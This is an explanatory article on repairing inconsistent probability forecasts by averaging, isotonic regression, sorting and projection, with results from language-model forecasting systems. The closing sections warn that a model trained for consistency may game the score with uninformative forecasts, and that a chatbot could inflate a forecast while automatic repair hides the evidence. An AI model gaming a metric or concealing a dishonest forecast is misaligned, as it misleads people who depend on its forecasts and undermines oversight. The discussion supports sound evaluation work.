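| Repair | By 2028 | By 2030 | Error if it opens by 2028 | Error if it opens in 2029 or 2030 | Error if it opens later or never |
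|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.850 | 0.650 | 0.250 |
| Lower the first | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.980 | 0.580 | 0.180 |
| Raise the second | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.720 | 0.520 | 0.320 |
| Average them | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.845 | 0.545 | 0.245 |
| Swap them | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.850 | 0.450 | 0.250 |

Lowering the first forecast makes the total worse if the bridge opens by 2028, and raising the second makes it worse if the bridge hasn't opened by 2030. Either change is a bet on the original number left in place. Averaging the two forecasts makes the total slightly better in every case. Swapping them leaves the total unchanged if the bridge opens by 2028 or hasn't opened by 2030, and makes it much better if the bridge opens between those dates.

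The choice between averaging and swapping depends on how likely the outer event is to happen without the inner one. If both events happen or neither does, averaging reduces the error by d²/2 for an inversion of size d, while swapping leaves it unchanged. If only the outer event happens, swapping reduces the error by 2d and averaging reduces it by d + d²/2. Swapping therefore has the lower expected error if the chance of the outer event happening alone is above d/2. For the bridge, swapping is better if the chance that it opens in 2029 or 2030 is above 5%.

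If one forecast is more reliable than the other, a weighted average makes sense. Suppose the 0.40 comes from one model run and the 0.30 is the mean of four runs. Giving the 0.30 four times the weight moves both forecasts to 0.32.

The arbitrage metric implies a slightly different average. Paleka and colleagues show that when two forecasts should be equal, the price that guarantees a trader the most profit is found by averaging the forecasts' log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and converting the result back to a probability. For 0.40 and 0.30 this gives 0.348, almost the same as the plain average. For 0.05 and 0.01 it gives 0.023, compared with a plain average of 0.030, because the drop from 5% to 1% is large in log-odds.

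### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression extends averaging to longer chains. It replaces the forecasts p₁, p₂, …, pₙ with the ordered series r₁ ≤ r₂ ≤ … ≤ rₙ that minimizes

Σ wᵢ (rᵢ − pᵢ)²

where the weights wᵢ are all 1 unless some forecasts deserve more trust than others. *Adversarial Sign-Corrupted Isotonic Regression* (2022) traces the method to several papers that statisticians wrote independently in the 1950s, including two from 1955.

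The usual way to find the solution is the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, described in *Centered Isotonic Regression* (2017), a paper on dose-response studies. The algorithm starts at the inner end of the chain, finds the first forecast that is higher than the next one, and replaces both with their average. If the new average is out of order with a neighbour, it pools that neighbour too, and it continues until nothing is out of order. The value of a pooled group is always the mean of the original forecasts in it.

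Suppose a forecaster gives the bridge 0.10 by 2027, 0.40 by 2028, 0.45 by 2029, 0.20 by 2030 and 0.55 by 2035.

| Step | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecasts | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Pool 2029 and 2030 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.55 |
| Pool 2028 with them | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

The first pooling step creates a new inversion, because 0.40 is above 0.325. The second step averages 0.40, 0.45 and 0.20 to get 0.35, which puts the chain in order. The forecast for 2028 has changed even though it was in order with both of its original neighbours.

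Computing time is rarely an obstacle, because a good implementation takes time proportional to the length of the chain, as *Omnipredicting Single-Index Models with Multi-Index Models* (2024) notes. Free software is also available. *Isotone Optimization in R*, by de Leeuw, Hornik and Mair, describes an R package that handles weights and ties.

The drawback is that pooled forecasts are equal, so the repaired chain gives the bridge no chance of opening in 2029 or 2030, which the forecaster probably never believed. The calculation doesn't use the dates themselves, so the result would be the same whether the middle three deadlines were a week or a decade apart.

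To avoid the flat stretch, a forecaster can keep 0.35 only for 2029, the middle of the pooled dates, and draw straight lines from there to the forecasts for 2027 and 2035. That gives 0.225 for 2028 and 0.383 for 2030. These numbers look more sensible but can be less accurate than the original forecasts. If the bridge opens during 2028, the total squared error is 1.515 for the original forecasts, 1.480 after isotonic regression and 1.616 after drawing the lines.

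### Sorting

Sorting is simpler than pooling. It puts the same five numbers in rising order: 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.45, 0.55. With only two out-of-order forecasts, sorting is the same as swapping them.

The main result on sorting comes from a related problem in economics. Economists often estimate a quantity's 10th percentile, 20th percentile and so on separately, and sometimes a higher percentile gets a lower estimate. *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing* (Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon, 2007) proved that sorting such estimates never takes them further from the true curve, by any of the usual measures of total distance, and usually brings them closer. This holds regardless of how the estimates were made or how bad they were.

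For forecasts, a short calculation gives the same result. Let a be the inner forecast and b the outer one, with a above b, and let Y₁ and Y₂ be their outcomes. Swapping a and b reduces the total squared error by

2(a − b)(Y₂ − Y₁)

The outer event happens whenever the inner one does, so Y₂ is never below Y₁ and the reduction is never negative. Repeatedly swapping neighbours that are out of order will sort any chain, so sorting can't worsen the total either.

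In the chain of five, sorting does much better than pooling if the bridge opens in 2029. Sorting reduces the total squared error from 1.315 to 0.915, while pooling reduces it to 1.180. Sorting also does better if the bridge opens in 2030. In every other case, sorting leaves the total unchanged and pooling reduces it by 0.035.

Chernozhukov and colleagues similarly recommend isotonic regression where the true curve is nearly flat and sorting where it is steep. In a simulation based on the earnings of Vietnam veterans, sorting did significantly better. If a bridge is years from completion, the probability that it will be finished barely changes from one weekly deadline to the next, so isotonic regression suits those forecasts. Deadlines several years apart usually make the curve steeper, which favors sorting.

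Sorting has a practical disadvantage when forecasts come with explanations. The 0.20 in the example came from an argument about 2030, perhaps that the builder would run out of money. After sorting, 0.20 becomes the forecast for 2028, and the argument no longer explains it.

### Why least-squares repair can't worsen the whole chain

Averaging the two bridge forecasts improved the total in all three cases, and isotonic regression improves it in every case for any chain that contains an inversion. The proof relies on the outcomes of nested events being in order. For three deadlines, the only possible outcomes are 0, 0, 0 (the bridge has not opened by the last deadline), 0, 0, 1 (it opens before the last deadline only), 0, 1, 1 and 1, 1, 1. None of these series ever decreases, so all four are among those that isotonic regression can choose.

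Let p be the original forecasts, r the repaired ones and Y the outcomes, each a list of n numbers. For any list x, |x|² is the sum of the squares of its numbers, so |Y − p|² is the total squared error of the original forecasts. The proof has three steps.

1. Any mixture of two ordered series is also ordered, so moving a fraction t of the way from r towards Y gives another ordered series. Because r is the closest ordered series to p, this new one can't be closer:

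|r + t(Y − r) − p|² ≥ |r − p|²

2. Expand the left side, cancel |r − p|², divide by t and let t shrink to zero. What remains is

(r − p)·(Y − r) ≥ 0

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

3. Split Y − p into Y − r and r − p, and expand the square:

|Y − p|² = |Y − r|² + |r − p|² + 2(r − p)·(Y − r) ≥ |Y − r|² + |r − p|²

The repaired forecasts therefore beat the original ones by at least |r − p|², the squared distance that the repair moved them. For the two bridge forecasts, this is 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005, which is how much averaging improved the total in two of the three cases. For the chain of five, it is 0.035.

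Mathematicians call r the projection of p onto the set of ordered series. The proof works for any set that contains every possible outcome and every mixture of its own members, so it also covers requirements such as "the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1". Predd and colleagues extend it to every proper scoring rule by replacing squared distance with a measure of distance that matches the rule. For logarithmic scoring, the matching way to repair a single inversion is to average the log-odds. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) extends the theorem to scoring rules that don't simply add up a penalty for each event.

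Correcting a large collection of related forecasts all at once can be slow. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* describes an algorithm that repeatedly corrects smaller groups of them. Stopping it early may leave some inconsistencies, but the forecasts will still have a better Brier score than the originals, however the events turn out.

The theorem doesn't establish a single best repair. Predd and colleagues give an example with forecasts of 0.95 for an inner event and 0.55 for an outer one. Forecasts of 0.60 and 0.90 have a lower total penalty than the originals in every case, but so do forecasts of 0.75 and 0.75, the least-squares repair. If only the outer event happens, 0.60 and 0.90 have a much lower penalty than 0.75 and 0.75 (0.37 against 0.625). Otherwise, 0.75 and 0.75 have a slightly lower penalty.

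### Why a single question can still get worse

The guarantee covers only the total for the whole chain. The next table splits the bridge's total between its two questions, before and after averaging.

| What happens | "By 2028", from 0.40 to 0.35 | "By 2030", from 0.30 to 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge opens by 2028 | 0.3600 to 0.4225 (worse) | 0.4900 to 0.4225 (better) |
| Bridge opens in 2029 or 2030 | 0.1600 to 0.1225 (better) | 0.4900 to 0.4225 (better) |
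| Bridge has not opened by 2030 | 0.1600 to 0.1225 (better) | 0.0900 to 0.1225 (worse) |

If the bridge hasn't opened by 2030, the repair will have made the 2030 forecast worse but improved the 2028 forecast by more. Someone who asked only about 2030 gets the worse forecast and doesn't see the improvement.

Yuan and colleagues make the same point with true probabilities instead of outcomes. In their example, a forecaster gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5%. Averaging changes both forecasts to 0.45. If the true probabilities are 0.50 and 0.40, both forecasts improve. If they are 0.40 and 0.30, the first forecast was exactly right and averaging makes it worse. Even then, the total squared distance from the truth falls from 0.040 to 0.025, because the second forecast improves by more than the first gets worse.

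This explains how projection can hurt measured accuracy without contradicting the theorem. A benchmark usually has a recorded outcome for only one question in each chain, because a language model wrote the others for the test. If the repair moves error from the unscored questions to the scored ones, the measured Brier score gets worse.

The guarantee also fails if the events aren't really nested. For example, if the "by 2030" question has stricter rules about what counts as open, the first question can resolve yes and the second no. In that case, averaging 0.40 and 0.30 raises the total squared error from 0.450 to 0.545.

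### Using the reasoning behind the forecasts

All these repairs use only the numbers. If the 0.40 came from an up-to-date construction schedule and the 0.30 from an old article about a funding dispute, averaging still gives them equal weight. Yuan and colleagues trained a language model to reconcile inconsistent forecasts based on the reasoning behind them.

In their system, Claude Opus 4.7 first writes related questions for each original one: its opposite, a nested chain and, where possible, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen. With the original, these form a cluster of about seven questions on average. GPT-5.1 with web search then forecasts each question separately, giving a probability, a short explanation, reasons for and against, and the main uncertainties. Finally, a smaller model reads the questions, forecasts and reasoning for the whole cluster and produces a new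 forecast for each question.

The smaller model is Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which Alibaba released for anyone to download. It answers yes or no instead of writing a number. The new forecast is the probability it assigns to "yes" divided by the total probability it assigns to "yes" and "no".

Yuan and colleagues trained the model to minimize a sum of three terms with almost equal weights:

loss = 0.33 × Brier score + 0.34 × distance from GPT-5.1's forecasts + 0.33 × inconsistency

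The Brier score covers only the original questions, because the training data contained no outcomes for the others. The distance term is the mean squared change from the model's starting forecasts, which discourages large changes. The inconsistency term adds the average drop in each chain to the squared errors for opposites and sets of alternatives. Drops in chains count five times as much as the other errors.

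All the original questions came from ForecastBench. The training questions date from March 2025 to February 2026. The test questions date from 10 May to 5 July 2026, after Qwen's release, so the model can't have learned their answers in its original training. Of the test questions, 243 came from prediction markets and 1,344 from public data sets, and the two groups count equally in the results.

The Brier score improved by 9.3%, from 0.1517 to 0.1375, averaged over three training runs. The average drop per step in the chains fell by 82.5%, from 1.86 percentage points to 0.32. The table compares these results with those from other ways of changing the same forecasts, including versions of the system with one part removed.

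| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in average drop |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | −9.3% | −82.5% |
| Trained without the inconsistency term | −9.7% | −37.4% |
| Given ten runs of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −49.8% |
| Trained without the written reasoning | −2.7% | −79.4% |
| GPT-5.1 in place of the trained model | −5.8% | −2.2% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −53.5% |
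| Projection | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to obey the rules, without the reasoning | +4.0% | −100% |

Projection, which is simple arithmetic, removes every inconsistency by definition. Here it also improved accuracy a little, although the theorem didn't guarantee this for the original questions alone. Asking GPT-5.1 to use its judgement about the events to adjust the numbers to fit the rules also removed every inconsistency, but made the forecasts less accurate.

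Without the written reasoning, the trained model was nearly as consistent but lost most of its gain in accuracy, and this difference was statistically significant.

The gain in accuracy seems to come mostly from learning from past outcomes and reading the reasoning, not from the greater consistency. Training without the inconsistency term gave about the same Brier score, and so did replacing the related questions with repeated runs of one question. The related questions and the inconsistency term seem mainly to improve consistency, so a forecaster can become much more consistent without losing accuracy.

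The advantage over averaging ten runs is less certain, because the difference between improvements of 9.3% and 6.6% could be chance (p = 0.21). The significance test may also make differences look more certain than they are, because it treats the questions as independent when many are the same question with different resolution dates. For someone who needs only one forecast, the two methods take a similar amount of computation. Averaging takes ten runs of GPT-5.1, and the alternative takes about seven runs plus one call to a smaller model that has to be trained first.

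Averaging ten runs improved accuracy by more than twice as much as projection, even though it left nearly half of the drops in place. This suggests that most of the error from random variation occurs without an inversion. If one run gives the bridge a probability of 0.50 by 2030 and the next gives 0.65, both may be in order with 0.40 by 2028, so projection changes neither. Averaging reduces the noise in every forecast. A sensible low-cost repair would be to average several runs first and then use isotonic regression on any inversions that remain.

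### A repair that changes with the question

ArbitrageForecaster, a system by Paleka and colleagues, applies the arbitrage calculation automatically. Given a question, it generates related questions, prompts a language model to forecast each one, and finds the consistent forecasts that would give a trader the largest guaranteed profit. It then returns the new forecast for the original question.

The system's answers to different questions can still be inconsistent, because each question gets its own set of related questions. Suppose the underlying forecasts for the bridge are 0.40 by 2028, 0.30 by 2030 and 0.20 by 2035. A system that averages each forecast with the next would answer 0.35 for 2028 and 0.25 for 2030, which is still an inversion of 0.10.

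The same problem could affect the system by Yuan and colleagues, who measured consistency within clusters that the model had read as a whole. If one user asks about 2028 and another about 2030, the system would build a separate cluster for each, and the two answers could conflict. A shared chain for all users would solve this, but someone would have to recognize that the two questions belong together.

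Paleka and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by applying ArbitrageForecaster to its own output up to four times. Using all ten of their checks four levels deep would cost about $2,500 per question, even with GPT-4o mini, a cheap model. They therefore tested only three checks: negation, rewording and expected evidence. Expected evidence requires the probability of an event to equal the average of its probabilities if another event does and does not happen, weighted by how likely each outcome is. They did not use the order rule for repairs.

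The table shows how the repairs affected results on the order rule and two other checks for the news questions, with the usual cut-off of 0.01 on the arbitrage metric.

| Repaired with | Order rule | "Both happen" | Conditional probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% fail | 20% fail | 88% fail | 0.185 |
| Negation, four levels | 3% | 65% | 96% | 0.201 |
| Rewording, four levels | 2% | 12% | 95% | 0.175 |
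| Negation and rewording, four levels | 0% | 39% | 98% | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence, four times | 6% | 5% | 87% | 0.173 |

Each repair made the forecasts more consistent on the check it used. The forecasts also followed the order rule more closely every time, but they didn't reliably improve on the other checks. Repairing negations more than tripled the failures on the check for two events both happening. Accuracy got worse in the two set-ups that used negation and slightly better in the other two, and Paleka and colleagues conclude that there was no reliable improvement.

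The forecasts may have followed the order rule better partly because the repairs averaged out noise. In the set-ups with negation, they may also have moved towards 50%, which would shrink the gaps between nested forecasts and push the Brier score towards 0.25. This shift can't be the full explanation, because after four levels of negation the average violation of the conditional-probability rule was 0.131, almost twice what a constant forecast of 50% would produce.

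### Training a model to pass the check

Repairing forecasts leaves the underlying forecaster unchanged. Developers could instead train a model by rewarding it for consistent forecasts, which is attractive because consistency can be scored without knowing the outcomes. But Paleka and colleagues warn that consistency is vulnerable to Goodhart's law, meaning that a model may learn to raise its score without improving at what the score is supposed to measure.

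The easiest shortcut is to make forecasts less informative. A constant forecast of 50% satisfies the rules for chains and opposites, two of the three in the inconsistency term that Yuan and colleagues used. It breaks the third, because the probabilities of three or more alternatives would add up to at least 1.5, but fewer than a quarter of the test questions had a usable set of alternatives. The inconsistency term alone would therefore have been a poor training target, but the Brier score and the distance from GPT-5.1's forecasts penalize this shortcut.

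Their results also show that a consistency score can favor the less accurate of two trained models. The version trained without the inconsistency term had an average drop of 0.0116 and a Brier score of 0.1370. The version trained without the written reasoning was more monotonic, with an average drop of only 0.0038, but less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.1476.

Training for accuracy can also improve consistency. Even without the inconsistency term, the trained model cut the average drop by 37%. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 questions that language models had written from news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date. They rewarded correct answers and well-judged probabilities, but not consistency, and the model still became much more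 consistent on long-term forecasts. Improved consistency is better evidence of improved forecasts when the model wasn't trained for consistency.

After a model has been trained on a monotonicity check, an inversion still proves that at least one forecast is wrong, but a pass is weaker evidence of accuracy. Paleka and colleagues measured correlations between consistency and accuracy in models that hadn't been trained on their checks, so those correlations may not hold for models that have.

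A developer can preserve some of a check's value by keeping part of it out of training. New chains alone are a weak test if they look like the training chains. A better test would be to train on thresholds and test on deadlines, or to train on order and test whether the forecast for "in 2029 or 2030" equals the gap between the forecasts for "by the end of 2028" and "by the end of 2030". Paleka and colleagues suggest choosing checks at random during training, since a model would struggle to satisfy many different rules without a consistent picture of the world. They also suggest using a second model to look for checks that the first is likely to fail.

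Repair and training can also hide signs of dishonesty. If the bridge builder's chatbot raises its 2028 forecast from 0.40 to 0.60 but leaves 2030 at 0.55, a monotonicity check flags the inversion. If the system averages the two forecasts before anyone sees them, both become 0.575 and the inversion disappears, but the 2028 forecast is still far too high and the 2030 forecast is now slightly too high. Anyone who repairs forecasts automatically should store the original numbers and run the check on those.
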